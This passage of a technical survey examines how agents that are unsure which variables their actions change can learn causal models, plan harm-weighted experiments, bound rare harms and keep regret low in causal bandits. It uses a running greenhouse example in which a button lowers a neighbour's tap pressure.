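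The rule becomes more useful if the controller must also keep each action's targets, and the changes to their rules, when it combines actions. The controller with the true graph correctly predicts that the button and the fertiliser together will raise growth by 1.6. Its rival must assume that both actions change the rules for both growth and moisture. If it also assumes that the changes to average growth add up, it predicts a rise of only 1. It could still avoid this error by treating the combination as a new action with its own targets, which the four requirements allow.

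If the controller declares an action's targets before the trial, it can no longer choose them afterward to match the readings. Suppose it declares that the hose will set moisture to 2 and directly change nothing else, and uses model A to predict that growth will average 2. If growth averages 0, an intervention on both moisture and growth would match the readings, but the declaration rules out treating the hose as that intervention, so the prediction fails. The failure counts against the model and the declaration together, and the controller cannot tell from it which was wrong.

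A record of such failures still lets the controller estimate how often it will miss an off-target effect, without deciding whether moisture drives growth. If it has declared the targets of 50 new buttons and missed an off-target effect on 12 of them, it should expect to miss one on about a quarter of similar buttons.

### Does laboratory practice settle the matter?

Scientists do refute causal models, and one reply to the argument is that they generally agree on what an experiment changes. Jørgensen and colleagues accept much of this. They think protocols, background knowledge and conventions often restrict which procedures count as an intervention, even if nobody writes the restrictions down. But they doubt that such a consensus exists for variables a machine has learned from raw data. They also doubt that humans and language models share one when the language model proposes the experiments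 and judges the results a human scientist reports.

Even in medicine, practice can leave this question open. Etievant and Viallon (2019), in *Which practical interventions does the do-operator refer to in causal inference?*, ask how obesity at age 20 affects the risk of cancer by age 50. People might stay lean by exercising for 45 or 72 minutes a day, or by eating a healthy diet. If a method affects cancer only through obesity, its effect on cancer is the effect of obesity, so it does not matter which of these methods a trial uses. If exercise also affects cancer by another route, the trial measures the effect of exercise, and obesity accounts for only part of it. To know that the choice of method doesn't matter, researchers must already know that the method has no other route to cancer. An agent that is unsure of its targets lacks this kind of knowledge.

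Philosophers have debated a similar circle since James Woodward's 2003 account of causation. Roughly, Woodward holds that X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. An intervention on X must cause X, override X's other causes, affect Y only through X, and be independent of the other causes of Y. The definitions of cause and intervention therefore rely on each other. Woodward replies that the circle is not vicious, because recognising an intervention on X requires knowledge of other causal relations but not of whether X causes Y.

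Baumgartner, in *Interdefining Causation and Intervention*, grants that Woodward's definitions are informative but argues that nobody could use them to discover causes. To establish that something is an intervention on X, a researcher must show that it causes X. Under Woodward's definition, showing this requires an intervention on the intervention, which requires another, and so on without end. Woodward answers that some cases are beyond doubt, such as a coin toss that assigns patients to a treatment. Baumgartner agrees that the coin toss is an intervention, but thinks our certainty must come from some other understanding of causation, for example one based on probabilities.

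Gijsbers and de Bruin (2014), in *How agency can solve interventionism's problem of circularity*, argue that people start with a simple notion of causing something by acting, which they can apply without first knowing any other causal facts. This notion cannot cover causal relations between events that are not actions, so people later generalise it into Woodward's interventionist notion. Gijsbers and de Bruin cite evidence from developmental psychology that children's causal reasoning develops in roughly this order.

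### What survives the argument

The greenhouse controller can also start from its own actions. Omar and Sofia agree on the numbers he got, even though they disagree about what he did. Likewise, the two rival controllers will measure the same distribution of readings under each action they try, and revising their targets cannot change that distribution.

The argument does cast doubt on predictions about actions the agent has not tried. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that without an explicit interpretation, it is unclear how to use a causal model to predict an action's effect unless someone has already observed the system under that action. They compare this to the statistician George Box's 1966 remark that to find out what happens when you interfere with a system, "you have to interfere with it".

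The agent must also attribute each result to the action that produced it. Spirtes and Scheines warn that a randomised trial of lowering total cholesterol would give a single answer, with no sign that the answer depended on how the trial lowered cholesterol. The result is correct for the diet or drug in the trial, but another diet could lower the total by the same amount and have the opposite effect on the heart. Likewise, the greenhouse controller should record the −1 at the neighbour's tap as an effect of pressing its button, not of raising moisture by 2, because a watering can might raise moisture just as much without affecting the tap.

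## Which experiments should the agent run, and what do they cost?

To predict the effects of an action it has not tried, an agent needs to know which way the arrows in its causal graph point. Data collected without acting usually leaves the direction of some arrows unknown, so the agent has to experiment. In active structure learning, it chooses actions that should reveal these directions in as few trials as possible, using each result to choose the next action. But these experiments have side effects too, and the ones that teach the agent fastest are not always the least harmful.

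### Cutting an edge

An edge is a direct link between two variables, whether or not the agent knows its direction. An action cuts an edge if it changes the rule for exactly one of the two variables.

In the greenhouse, no-op records show that moisture and growth are linked, but not which drives the other. The agent can find out by taking an action that directly changes only moisture, because growth will then change only if moisture drives it. An action that directly changes both variables would change growth in either case. Both models still predict the same readings after an action that directly changes neither.

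One cut can settle the direction of several arrows. Suppose the direction of the link between growth and harvest size is also undecided, and moisture and harvest size vary together in the no-op records, but only through growth. Once the controller knows that moisture drives growth, it can infer that growth drives harvest size, because moisture and harvest size would be independent if harvest size drove growth. Loops are also banned, so if A drives B and B drives C, any direct link between A and C must point from A to C.

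The agent can't infer the direction of every edge this way. It has to cut each covered edge, which is an edge between two variables that have the same direct causes, not counting each other. Choo and colleagues build on an earlier result that cutting all the covered edges is enough to determine the direction of every edge in the graph. In the example, only the edge between moisture and growth is covered.

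### Actions that miss

An agent may not be able to choose exactly which variables it hits. In the off-target model of Choo and colleagues, each attempt hits a random set of variables. Their guarantees assume that the agent knows how likely each action is to cut each edge, sees afterwards which variables it hit, already has the equivalence class that unlimited no-op data would give it, and learns an edge's direction whenever it cuts that edge.

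The controller needs to see which variables its actions hit, because otherwise it could keep a wrong graph by revising its list of targets to fit each result. Under further assumptions, it can sometimes infer the targets from the readings instead. Choo and colleagues think geneticists can often estimate the chance of cutting each edge, because the target gene's sequence indicates which other genes CRISPR might hit. Naoe and colleagues' comparison of prediction programs gives less reason for confidence in such estimates.

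If an action hits variables u and v independently, with probabilities p_u and p_v, the chance that it cuts the edge between them is

p_u(1 − p_v) + p_v(1 − p_u)

Suppose a sprinkler hits moisture with probability 0.9 and growth, by battering the leaves, with probability 0.2. It cuts the edge when it hits exactly one of them, which has probability 0.9 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.74, so the controller needs about 1.4 tries on average. A fogging machine that hits each with probability 0.9 cuts the edge with probability only 0.18, so the controller needs about 5.6 tries. The fogger is less useful for learning because it usually hits both.

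The agent can plan its experiments with these cutting probabilities alone, without knowing which variables each action tends to hit. Choo and colleagues point out that an action that always hits one end of an edge cuts it with probability 1, and so does an action that always hits the other end. But the two actions do very different harm if one end is the soil and the other is the neighbour's tap.

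### How close to the best plan can the agent get?

Suppose the agent has a guess about the whole graph and wants to check it. Choo and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a known problem called stochastic set cover, in which each purchase covers a random selection of items and the buyer wants to cover them all as cheaply as possible. Here the items are the covered edges and the purchases are actions. Let w_i be the cost of action i, c_i(e) the chance that it cuts edge e, and x_i the average number of times the agent uses it. The agent first solves

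minimise Σ_i w_i x_i, subject to Σ_i c_i(e) x_i ≥ 1 for every covered edge e

The constraint requires each edge to be cut at least once on average, so some edges may still remain uncut by chance. The algorithm therefore uses each action about 9 ln d times as often as the solution specifies, where d is the number of edges to cut, and starts again if any edge remains uncut. For n variables, its expected cost is within a factor of order log n of the lowest possible. No fast algorithm can guarantee a factor much below ln n unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

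Finding the graph without a good guess is harder. Suppose a hub variable is linked to 100 outer variables. One of them drives the hub, and the hub drives the other 99. Each action directly changes one outer variable, and none directly changes the hub. An agent that already knew which variable drives the hub could confirm it with one experiment, but otherwise it has to try them in turn. That takes about 50 experiments on average if all 100 are equally likely. Choo and colleagues use this example to prove that no algorithm can come close to matching an oracle that is given the graph.

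They therefore use a fairer benchmark, the cost of confirming the most expensive graph in the equivalence class. If the hub drives all 100 outer variables, even an oracle must act on every one of them to confirm it. Their search algorithm's expected cost is within a factor of order log⁴ n of this benchmark. The algorithm repeatedly finds a group of variables that would split the undecided part of the graph into pieces at most half the size, then determines the directions of the arrows within that group. If this leaves a large piece intact, it does extra work to break it up. The guarantee describes how the cost grows but can't predict the cost of a particular search, since ln⁴ 100 is already about 450 before any constant factor.

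Neither guarantee holds if the agent doesn't know its chances of cutting each edge. In an appendix, Choo and colleagues describe a graph in which only one of k actions ever cuts a covered edge. An agent that knows which action this is can repeat it until it has finished, while one that doesn't may have to try all k, even if it knows which edges it needs to cut. An agent with a thousand unfamiliar actions would therefore have to spend much of its effort learning what they affect.

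The team also ran simulations with random graphs of 10 to 50 variables and with published networks. In some simulations, an action changed a random variable near the intended one, while in others it always changed the intended variable but often changed its neighbours too. The team's algorithm did much better than choosing actions at random, and better than a plan fixed in advance. It did about as well as two older algorithms, which the team adapted by repeating each action until it had the intended result, and sometimes one of these did better. The team had no real data to test on, because such data would have to include the results of every experiment an algorithm might choose.

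### Learning only what the agent needs

An agent can learn how one new action affects the neighbour's tap without learning the whole graph. In *Matching a Desired Causal State via Shift Interventions*, Zhang, Squires and Uhler (2021) show that a narrower goal can require fewer experiments. They consider a biologist who wants to turn one type of cell into another by finding the intervention that gives every gene the desired average activity. In one family of graphs, built by joining r groups of four variables, learning every arrow takes a number of experiments proportional to r, while finding the right intervention takes a number proportional to log r. They also allow a limit on how many variables each experiment changes, because knocking out too many genes at once often kills the cell.

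With a fixed budget, the best set of experiments may not include the one that is best on its own. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) scores experiments by how much they can narrow the possible range of one effect. In its example from a health survey, one experiment costs 1 and scores 0.44, another costs 2 and scores 0.50, and running both still scores 0.50. Replacing the second with an experiment that scores 0.36 on its own raises the combined score to 0.78 at the same total cost.

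In *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) train a program to choose experiments. On simulated systems with five variables, the program's median error was 0.61, compared with 1.99 for a Bayesian design method using the same number of interventions. When several causes influenced one variable, the program learned to concentrate its interventions on those causes.

### Counting the harm

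The 200 presses that measured the button's effects also lowered the neighbour's pressure 200 times. Methods that only minimise the number of trials ignore these side effects, and may even select the most disruptive experiments. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *FOCUS*, study an agent that starts with no data and can either observe the system or set one variable to any value within a permitted range. They prove that, for linear systems with Gaussian noise, the agent can learn as fast as possible using only observation and experiments that set a variable to one end of its range. In a greenhouse, this agent's experiments would make the soil as wet or as dry as permitted.

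The weights w_i in the set-cover problem can measure harm rather than money or time. Suppose each use of the sprinkler lowers the neighbour's pressure by 1 and each use of the fogger lowers it by 0.1. Because real readings are noisy, the controller might need 30 cuts for a reliable result. That takes about 41 uses of the sprinkler, for a total drop of 41, or 167 uses of the fogger, for a total drop of about 17. The fogger is slower but does less than half the harm. The theorems of Choo and colleagues allow unequal weights, although their simulations weight every action equally.

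However, the agent must know the weights before it starts, and it may be experimenting to learn how much harm each action does. It could start with pessimistic weights and lower them as results come in, but somebody would still have to supply the first ones. Adding up weights also assumes harm accumulates evenly. But breaking a vase does all its damage the first time, and a neighbour who doesn't notice one drop in pressure might be furious after 200.

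Stopping early can also reduce the harm. Suppose the controller must determine whether its button lowers the pressure by 1 or not at all, with a 1 per cent risk of error either way. If it fixes the number of trials in advance, it needs about 44 presses and as many no-ops. If it checks after every pair of trials and stops when the readings favour one answer by 99 to 1, it needs about 20 presses on average. The saving disappears if the true drop is 0.5, halfway between the two possibilities, because the controller then needs about 50 presses on average.

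The stopping rule must allow for repeated checking. A controller that ran an ordinary 5 per cent test after every press, and stopped at the first positive result, would raise false alarms far more than 5 per cent of the time. Xu and Zhang cite a review of clinical trials which found that stopping early for apparent benefit can exaggerate a treatment's effect, though continuing for too long may expose more patients to the worse treatment. Their rule stops once the data rule out every other graph and every set of weights that differs by more than a chosen margin. The expected number of trials grows with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the permitted risk of error, so reducing δ from 5 per cent to 0.05 per cent requires roughly 2.5 times as many trials. They tested the method only on simulated systems of five to seven variables, and it assumes that each intervention directly changes only its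 intended variable.

### Experiments within limits

*Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) presents a method that tries to avoid harmful experiments altogether. The method learns which settings of a mobile phone network keep its service within agreed limits. It first uses observations of the running network and a known causal graph to estimate which other settings are safe. It then experiments only inside this estimated safe region, choosing the setting with the most uncertainty per unit of cost, and expands the region as results come in.

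In a simulation with two controls, the method made about 6 unsafe interventions before it settled, compared with more than 60,000 for each of two reinforcement learning methods designed for safety. Hammar and colleagues acknowledge that those methods aim to find a good policy rather than map the safe region, so the comparison favours their own method. When the safe region kept changing, their method made about 20 unsafe interventions. It guaranteed only that the whole estimated region was safe with a probability of at least 80 per cent, and a setting counted as safe if it met the limits at least 80 per cent of the time.

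The method needs the causal graph, which had 220 variables and 367 arrows for the test network, and a list of limits the network must stay within. If a greenhouse controller's list had no limit for the neighbour's tap, the method would treat draining that tap as safe.

*CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) proposes a check on AI agents that delete files, restart services or change databases. Before each action, a program determines whether past records and an assumed causal graph are enough to identify the action's effect. If they are, it approves or rejects the action based on a cautious estimate of the benefit. If they aren't, it allows an experiment only when the action is reversible and its cost is below a limit, and otherwise tells the agent not to act. The program approved no harmful actions in a benchmark of 1,890 simulated cases. However, the benchmark supplied the graph and labelled each action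 as reversible or not, whereas an agent that doesn't know what its action changes can't be sure that the action is reversible.

### Harm that is rare and irreversible

Suppose a press occasionally bursts a pipe. If the chance is p on each press, independently of the others, then the chance of n presses without a burst is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

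After n presses without a burst, 3/n is therefore an upper bound on p with 95 per cent confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication. The 200 presses in the greenhouse show only that p is below about 1.5 per cent. Rovai's 1,890 cases without a harmful approval are compatible with a rate as high as 1 in 630.

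To bound the burst rate at 1 in 10,000, the controller needs about 30,000 presses without a burst. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, those presses would burst three pipes on average, with only a 5 per cent chance of bursting none. The same is true for any target rate, because a lower rate requires more presses. Stopping after the first burst limits the damage, but that burst may be the one it was most important to avoid.

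Drug regulators accept much weaker bounds. For drugs that treat long-term, non-life-threatening conditions, the FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) recommends that about 1,500 people take the drug before approval, 100 of them for a full year. By the same rule, a harm that appears quickly could affect 1 in 500 users without appearing in the trials, and one that takes a year to develop could affect 3 in 100. The FDA says it expects some risks to emerge only after approval. For self-driving cars, *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock, calculates that demonstrating reliability by test-driving alone would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions.

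The rule also works only if the agent notices the harm when it happens. When a study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked. Without a gauge on the neighbour's tap, 30,000 presses with no observed harm put no bound on how often the tap runs dry.

The agent can sometimes save trials by splitting a rare event into stages, an old idea that *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) applies to AI agents. Suppose a pipe can burst only if a valve sticks and the pressure then surges. The controller could press the button 368 times to see whether the valve sticks, then run 368 trials on a test rig with the valve already stuck. If nothing goes wrong in either set, it can be 95 per cent confident that both stages have probabilities below 1 in 100, which puts the probability of a burst below 1 in 10,000. This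 takes 736 trials instead of 30,000. But the controller needs to know that the pipe can't burst any other way, and it may not have that causal knowledge.

An upper bound is also a poor substitute for a best estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such bounds out of caution can backfire in later decisions, and recommend combining the data with whatever else is known. After 200 safe presses, two standard priors meant to express ignorance give average estimates of 0.5 and 0.25 per cent for the chance of a burst, well below the bound of 1.5 per cent. A controller that used the bound would refuse many presses that are worth the risk. An engineer who knows the pipes might justify a much lower or much higher estimate than either prior gives.

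To limit the expected harm from an event, the agent needs to know how bad the event could be as well as how unlikely it is. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) points out that no amount of sampling can bound the expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage. Suppose 30,000 trials give a bound of 1 in 10,000 on the probability that a press bursts a pipe. If a burst pipe does at most 1,000 units of damage, the expected damage is below 0.1 per press, but if it could flood the neighbour's house and do a million, the same trials only keep the expected damage below 100.

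## What do regret bounds for causal bandits say about side effects?

An agent with a job to do can't spend all its time on experiments. In a bandit problem, it chooses one of K actions in each round and tries to keep its regret, the reward it loses by not always choosing the best action, low while it learns which action is best. A causal bandit uses causal knowledge to lower the regret, and a regret bound is an upper limit on that regret. Whether low regret also limits side effects, or even requires the agent to know about them, depends on which variables count towards the reward.

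### What a known graph is worth

An ordinary bandit algorithm learns about each action only by taking it. Lattimore, Lattimore and Reid (2016), in *Causal Bandits*, showed how a causal graph lets an agent learn about several actions at once. In their example, a farmer's crop depends on temperature, a soil nutrient and moisture. Each season she can control at most one of these, using heat lamps, fertiliser or irrigation. The rest vary with the weather, and she observes all three along with the harvest. If the three vary independently and each affects the crop directly, she learns as much about irrigation from a season that happened to be wet as from one in which she irrigated.

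Their algorithm therefore spends half of its T rounds on the no-op. It divides the other half among the actions whose settings rarely occur naturally. They measure its success by simple regret, which is the difference in average reward between the best action and the one the algorithm recommends at the end. With m causes that each take two values, simple regret is, up to constants and logarithms,

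√(r/T) with the graph, √(m/T) without it

Here r is the smallest integer, at least 2, such that at most r causes have a value that occurs with probability below 1/r. If every cause behaves like a fair coin, r is 2. If every cause always has the same value unless someone changes it, r is m. With 100 fair-coin causes, using the graph reduces the number of rounds needed by a factor of roughly 50. In the worst case, no algorithm can improve on √(r/T) by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

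This method also harms the neighbours less, because half the rounds have no side effects. But it works only if the farmer is right about what her actions change. Suppose the chance of a good harvest is 0.4, plus 0.3 if the soil is wet and 0.2 if the nutrient is present. The nutrient is present in half of all seasons, so naturally wet seasons succeed 80 per cent of the time. If irrigation also washes out the nutrient, irrigated seasons succeed only 70 per cent of the time, and the farmer cannot discover this difference from no-op seasons, however many she observes.

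For more complicated graphs, Lattimore and colleagues also assume that the agent already knows how each action changes the distribution of the reward's direct causes. Much of the later work does not assume a known graph, but the agent usually still knows which variables it sets. Not knowing which variables an action changes is a different problem, which would remain even if no variable influenced any other.

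### When the agent does not know which variables it affects

*Uplifting Bandits* (Hsieh, Kasiviswanathan and Kveton, 2022) studies this problem for a reward that is the sum of m variables. The agent observes all m variables, and each action changes the distributions of at most s of them. For example, an online shop chooses between marketing campaigns that each affect only some customers, and the variables are the amounts the customers spend. The model does not separate an action's direct targets from variables further downstream, so the agent's unknown is which variables each action affects. The uplift of an action is the sum of its effects on these variables relative to the no-op.

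The standard bandit algorithm, upper confidence bound (UCB), scores each action by its average reward so far plus a margin of error, and takes the action with the highest score. The margin shrinks each time the agent takes the action, so a poor action's score soon falls. But the total reward includes the noise of all m variables, even those the action doesn't affect. If these noises can be correlated, UCB's regret grows with m². An agent that adds up only the affected variables can replace m² with s², where s is the number of variables each action affects. With 100 customers and campaigns that each affect 10, s² is a hundred times smaller than m².

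How much of this saving the agent keeps depends on what it knows. In the table, the baseline is each variable's average under the no-op, and u is a lower limit on the size of any effect. Every inferior action falls short of the best one by the same amount, Δ. The regret bound is the last column multiplied by K/Δ and by a term that grows with log T.

| What the agent knows | Algorithm | Factor in the regret bound |
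|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the structure | UCB | 8m² |
| Affected variables and baseline | UPUCB (bl) | 8s² |
| Affected variables | UPUCB | 32s² |
| Baseline and the limit s | UPUCB-nAff (bl) | 32s² |
| The limit s | UPUCB-nAff | 512s² |
| Baseline and the limit u | UPUCB-iLift (bl) | 8c², where c is Δ/u, but at least s and at most m |
| The limit u | UPUCB-iLift | 8c², where c is 2Δ/u, but at least 2s and at most 2m |

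An agent that knows which variables its actions affect, but not the baseline, can estimate the baseline without ever taking the no-op. For example, a shop that runs a campaign aimed at students can observe what pensioners spend when they are not targeted. To learn the same thing from the no-op, the agent would have to take it often and give up a lot of reward.

If the agent knows only the baseline and s, it has to find the affected variables as it goes. It lists a variable as affected by an action once the variable's baseline falls outside the margin of error around its average under that action. It then fills the list up to s variables with those that might still have gained the most. Finding affected variables matters most when the action harms some of them, because a list based only on possible gains would leave out the losses and badly overrate the action. If the agent doesn't know the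 baseline, it uses its most frequent action as a substitute, which can differ from any other action in at most 2s variables because each action affects at most s.

Knowing u instead tells the agent how many trials it needs to find all the affected variables. It takes the action

(8/u²) ln(1/δ′)

times and lists every variable whose average is more than u/2 from the baseline. For m variables, the chance of any mistake in the list is at most 2mδ′. With 100 variables, noise of standard deviation 1 and a 5 per cent risk of a mistake, this takes 67 trials if every effect is at least 1, and 6,636 if effects can be as small as 0.1. But UPUCB-iLift (bl) does not complete these trials for an action that is clearly much worse than the best one. It has low regret partly because it never finds out what such actions affect.

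Without the baseline, knowing u helps only under a stronger assumption. If an action affects a variable, the variable's average under that action must differ by at least u from its average under every other action. Two buttons that each lowered the pressure at the neighbour's tap by 1 would violate this assumption.

For an agent that knows only s, the constants in the table cancel most of the hundredfold reduction. With 100 variables and s = 10, its factor is 51,200, compared with 80,000 for UCB. These are worst-case guarantees, but Hsieh and colleagues also prove that the agent needs some prior knowledge. For any algorithm that uses none and still learns the best action in every such problem, there is a problem where each inferior action adds at least (2m²/Δ) log T to its regret in the long run. This is because, over any fixed number of rounds, an action that doesn't affect 90 customers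 can look the same as one that changes what each of them spends by a tiny amount. The same lower bound applies if the agent sees only the total reward. If it sees every variable and knows which ones each action affects, the bound falls to (2s²/Δ) log T.

In simulations with 10 actions, 100 variables and 10 affected variables per action, estimating uplifts led to much lower regret than using total rewards alone. Not knowing the baseline raised regret only a little when the agent knew the affected variables. Not knowing the affected variables raised it more, especially in a second experiment based on advertising data, with 100,000 users and campaigns that affected up to 12,654 of them. The algorithm was also tested with wrong values of s, the number of variables each action affects, when the true value was 10. With 15 it explored more than necessary but still learned. With 8 it could compensate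 by exploring more, but with 5 it failed however much it explored. An agent that badly underestimates how many variables its actions affect may therefore never find its best action.

Every variable in this model counts towards the reward, so the agent can't ignore harm to any of them, but a gain elsewhere can offset that harm. If the greenhouse's reward were growth plus tap pressure, pressing the button would score 1 − 1 = 0, the same as doing nothing.

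### When the agent does not know the graph

In *Linear Causal Bandits*, Yan and Tajer (2024) consider an agent that knows which rules its actions change but not how the variables are connected. Each variable has an ordinary rule and an altered one, both linear but with different weights on the variable's causes. An action can switch any set of variables to their altered rules. Adding fertiliser in the greenhouse is such an action because it makes growth respond more to moisture.

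With m variables there are 2^m such actions, but the agent can learn the two rules for each variable and calculate the effect of any combination. The regret of their algorithm, GA-LCB, is at most of order

(κd)^(L − 1/2) √T + d + Rm

ignoring logarithms. The in-degree d is the largest number of direct causes that any variable has, and L is the number of arrows in the longest causal path. The constant κ is greater than 1 and allows for the extra causes that the algorithm may list by mistake. L appears in the exponent because the influence of a variable on the reward is a product of weights along each path, and there can be about d^L paths, so small errors in the weights can build up. For d = 3 and κ close to 1, the factor in front of √T is about 47 when L is 4 and about 420 when L is 6.

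Yan and Tajer also prove that any algorithm, even one that knows which variables are linked, has regret of at least order d^(L − 3/2) √T on some problem. Their upper and lower bounds therefore differ by a factor of d and a power of κ. The number of variables appears only in the term Rm, which does not grow with T, so a system with thousands of variables and short paths can be easier in the long run than a small one with long paths.

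The term Rm is the cost of an initial exploration stage. The agent repeats the no-op and each action that alters a single rule, and compares every variable's average under each action with its average under the no-op. If the two differ by more than η/2, it counts the variable as downstream of the one whose rule it altered. This is the comparison of averages that measures side effects without a graph, and the agent makes it for every variable, whether or not the variable matters to the reward. The number of repetitions of each action is

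(32B²/η²) ln(2m²/δ)

where B limits the overall size of the readings and δ is the permitted risk of error. For three variables, B = 5 and a 5 per cent risk, each action needs about 4,700 trials if η is 1 and about 18,800 if η is 0.5.

The algorithm assumes that changing a variable's rule shifts the average of every downstream variable by more than η, except when the changed variable has no causes. If the agent sets η to 1, it will normally record no effect from an action that lowers the neighbour's pressure by 0.4. The fertiliser breaks the assumption for any η because it leaves average growth unchanged.

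A further problem is that the algorithm can measure an off-target effect and then discard it. Suppose the fertiliser also directly lowered the neighbour's tap pressure by 2. The exploration stage would detect the drop and treat it as a possible effect of growth. The algorithm would then check the no-op data, find that growth and pressure are unrelated, and remove the arrow between them. Its final model would predict that the fertiliser has no effect on the tap. The method relies on the agent knowing its targets, so the model can't represent a direct effect on anything else.

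After the exploration stage, the agent needs only the part of the graph that leads to the reward. Ignoring the rest can reduce d and L in the first term of the bound. It doesn't reduce the amount of exploration needed, because the agent has to test every variable to find out which ones lead to the reward.

### Low regret without knowing the causes

*Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* (Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash, 2026) shows that learning even just the reward's direct causes can conflict with keeping regret low. Its construction works like a panel of ten switches, all initially off. Turning on the first three turns on all the others. The agent can set at most three switches per round. The reward averages 1 when three particular switches are on and 0 otherwise, but the agent doesn't know which three.

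Turning on the first three turns on everything, so it always earns the reward but gives no information about which three matter. To find out, the agent has to turn on a different three, and if the first three were the right ones, it earns nothing that round.

If the agent's chance of naming the wrong causes shrinks as fast as exp(−T^α), where α is between 0 and 1, its worst-case regret must grow at least in proportion to T^α. Trying every set of switches equally often achieves α = 1, but the agent loses reward at a constant rate while it does so.

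How serious this conflict is depends on how certain the agent needs to be. If the noise in the reward has standard deviation 1, an intermediate step in the proof shows that the agent must try each wrong set at least 2 ln(1/(4δ)) times on average to keep its risk of error below δ. Ten switches give 120 possible sets of three, so if the first three switches are the right ones, the agent has 119 wrong sets to rule out. It loses at least 766 units of reward if it accepts a 1 per cent risk of error, and about 2,960 if it accepts only a one-in-a-million risk. Either loss is small for an agent that expects to run for a million rounds.

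The trade-off would also be weaker in a less artificial system. Shahverdikondori and colleagues point out that if every variable sometimes took each of its values by chance, an agent that kept choosing the best action would still see other combinations of values. Their results also cover only hard interventions, so they may not apply to actions such as fertilising.

The example is more troubling for side effects than for learning. If only the last three switches matter, turning on just those three earns the full reward and leaves the other seven off. An agent that turns on the first three also has no regret, but it changes all ten.

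Their algorithm for an unknown graph makes similar choices. It searches only actions that set as many variables as the agent is allowed to set, because at least one of these is always among the best. It runs UCB on a random sample of them. Suppose there are eight variables with three values each, the agent can set six at once, and only one variable directly affects the reward. There are 20,412 actions that set six variables, and at least a quarter of them set that variable to its best value. For 10,000 rounds, the algorithm needs to sample about 18 actions to have a 99 per cent chance of including a best one. In a simulation with these numbers, a version that reused data more efficiently had less than a twentieth of the regret of a method that identified the direct causes first. The action the algorithm ends up with may set five variables to arbitrary values for no benefit.

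If there are hidden common causes, the agent needs to know more of the causal graph. *Partial Structure Discovery is Sufficient for No-regret Learning in Causal Bandits* (Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu, 2024) gives an example with two switches and a hidden coin. The second switch matches the first if the coin shows tails and is its opposite if the coin shows heads. The reward depends on the second switch and the coin in the same way, so the two reversals cancel and the reward always equals the first switch. Setting the first switch to 1 therefore always earns 1. The second switch is the only one that directly affects the reward, but setting it to either value earns 1 only half the time.

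In such cases the agent has to learn the connections among the reward's ancestors, which are the variables with a chain of arrows leading to the reward. It also has to find every hidden common cause that links the reward to an ancestor, and some of those that link ancestors to each other. If it misses one, it may permanently rule out the best action and lose reward in every later round. Elahi and colleagues prove that the agent can ignore everything else and still have sublinear regret, which means its average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Their guarantee assumes that every causal effect is above a known minimum size. The first step of their algorithm finds which variables each variable influences, so it could collect some evidence about side effects, but the later steps use only the ancestors.

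The pressure at the neighbour's tap (X3) is not an ancestor of plant growth. Consider two greenhouses that are identical except that a press lowers the tap pressure by 1 in one and by 100 in the other. If the reward is growth, a controller that never reads the gauge behaves the same way in both and has the same regret, which is zero if it always presses. Therefore, no regret bound for this reward can imply that the controller knows its effect on the tap, even if it has a gauge.

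Low regret can also require a controller to choose the more harmful of two actions. Suppose a second button raises growth by 0.99 and leaves the tap alone. Each press of that button loses 0.01 of reward, so a controller with sublinear regret will press it in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero.

### Agents that succeed at more than one task

The agent with the ten switches succeeds only while the wiring stays the same. If somebody disconnects the first three switches from the rest, turning them on no longer works unless they are the three that matter. An agent that could cope with every such change would need to know more about the system.

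Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a result of this kind in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. Their agent always makes the best decision after changes to the environment, such as fixing a variable's value or adding a constant to it, and after random mixtures of these changes. Except in some finely tuned environments, its decisions reveal the causal graph and the probabilities for all the ancestors of its utility. If its decisions are only close to the best, they reveal an approximate model that may lack some weak arrows.

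The proof looks for the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a greenhouse controller decides whether to open a vent, and its utility depends on the outdoor temperature, which the vent does not affect. In a heatwave, opening the vent is worth 1 more than keeping it shut. Now suppose there is a heatwave with probability p and some other change to the weather otherwise. If the controller starts opening the vent when p passes 0.2, then opening it after the other change must be worth x, where

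0.2 · 1 + 0.8x = 0, so x = −0.25

Enough of these switching points determine the whole model of the ancestors.

The theorem does not cover the neighbour's tap, because tap pressure is not an ancestor of the controller's utility. It also assumes that the agent's decision does not influence any ancestor of its utility. This assumption holds for the vent and the outdoor temperature, but not for the button, which raises growth by wetting the soil. The theorem is about what an agent must know of the world in which it decides, and it does not cover most side effects.

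Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do cover the effects of an agent's own actions. Their agent sees the full state of its environment and pursues goals made up of as many as n steps. Its chance of achieving any such goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. They show how to recover from its choices the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to another given state, with an error of at most

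√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method gives the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways, and the agent's choice indicates which way is more likely to succeed. If tap pressure is part of the state, the recovered model includes the button's effect on it. But the theorem requires an agent that is competent at goals throughout the environment, including raising and lowering the tap pressure, so it doesn't apply to a controller that can only grow plants.

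Rare harm can also be missing from the model. For goals of up to 101 steps and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 when the true probability is one half, and at most 0.015 when it is 1 per cent. The model could therefore put the probability of a burst pipe at zero when it is really 1 per cent, and still be within the bound. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, so their result does not cover irreversible damage such as a broken vase. They also prove that an agent that is good only at achieving immediate results need not have a model.

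Both theorems are about information that someone could extract from the agent's behaviour. An agent may have a good model of what happens to its neighbour's water and still press the button if its goal gives it no reason not to.

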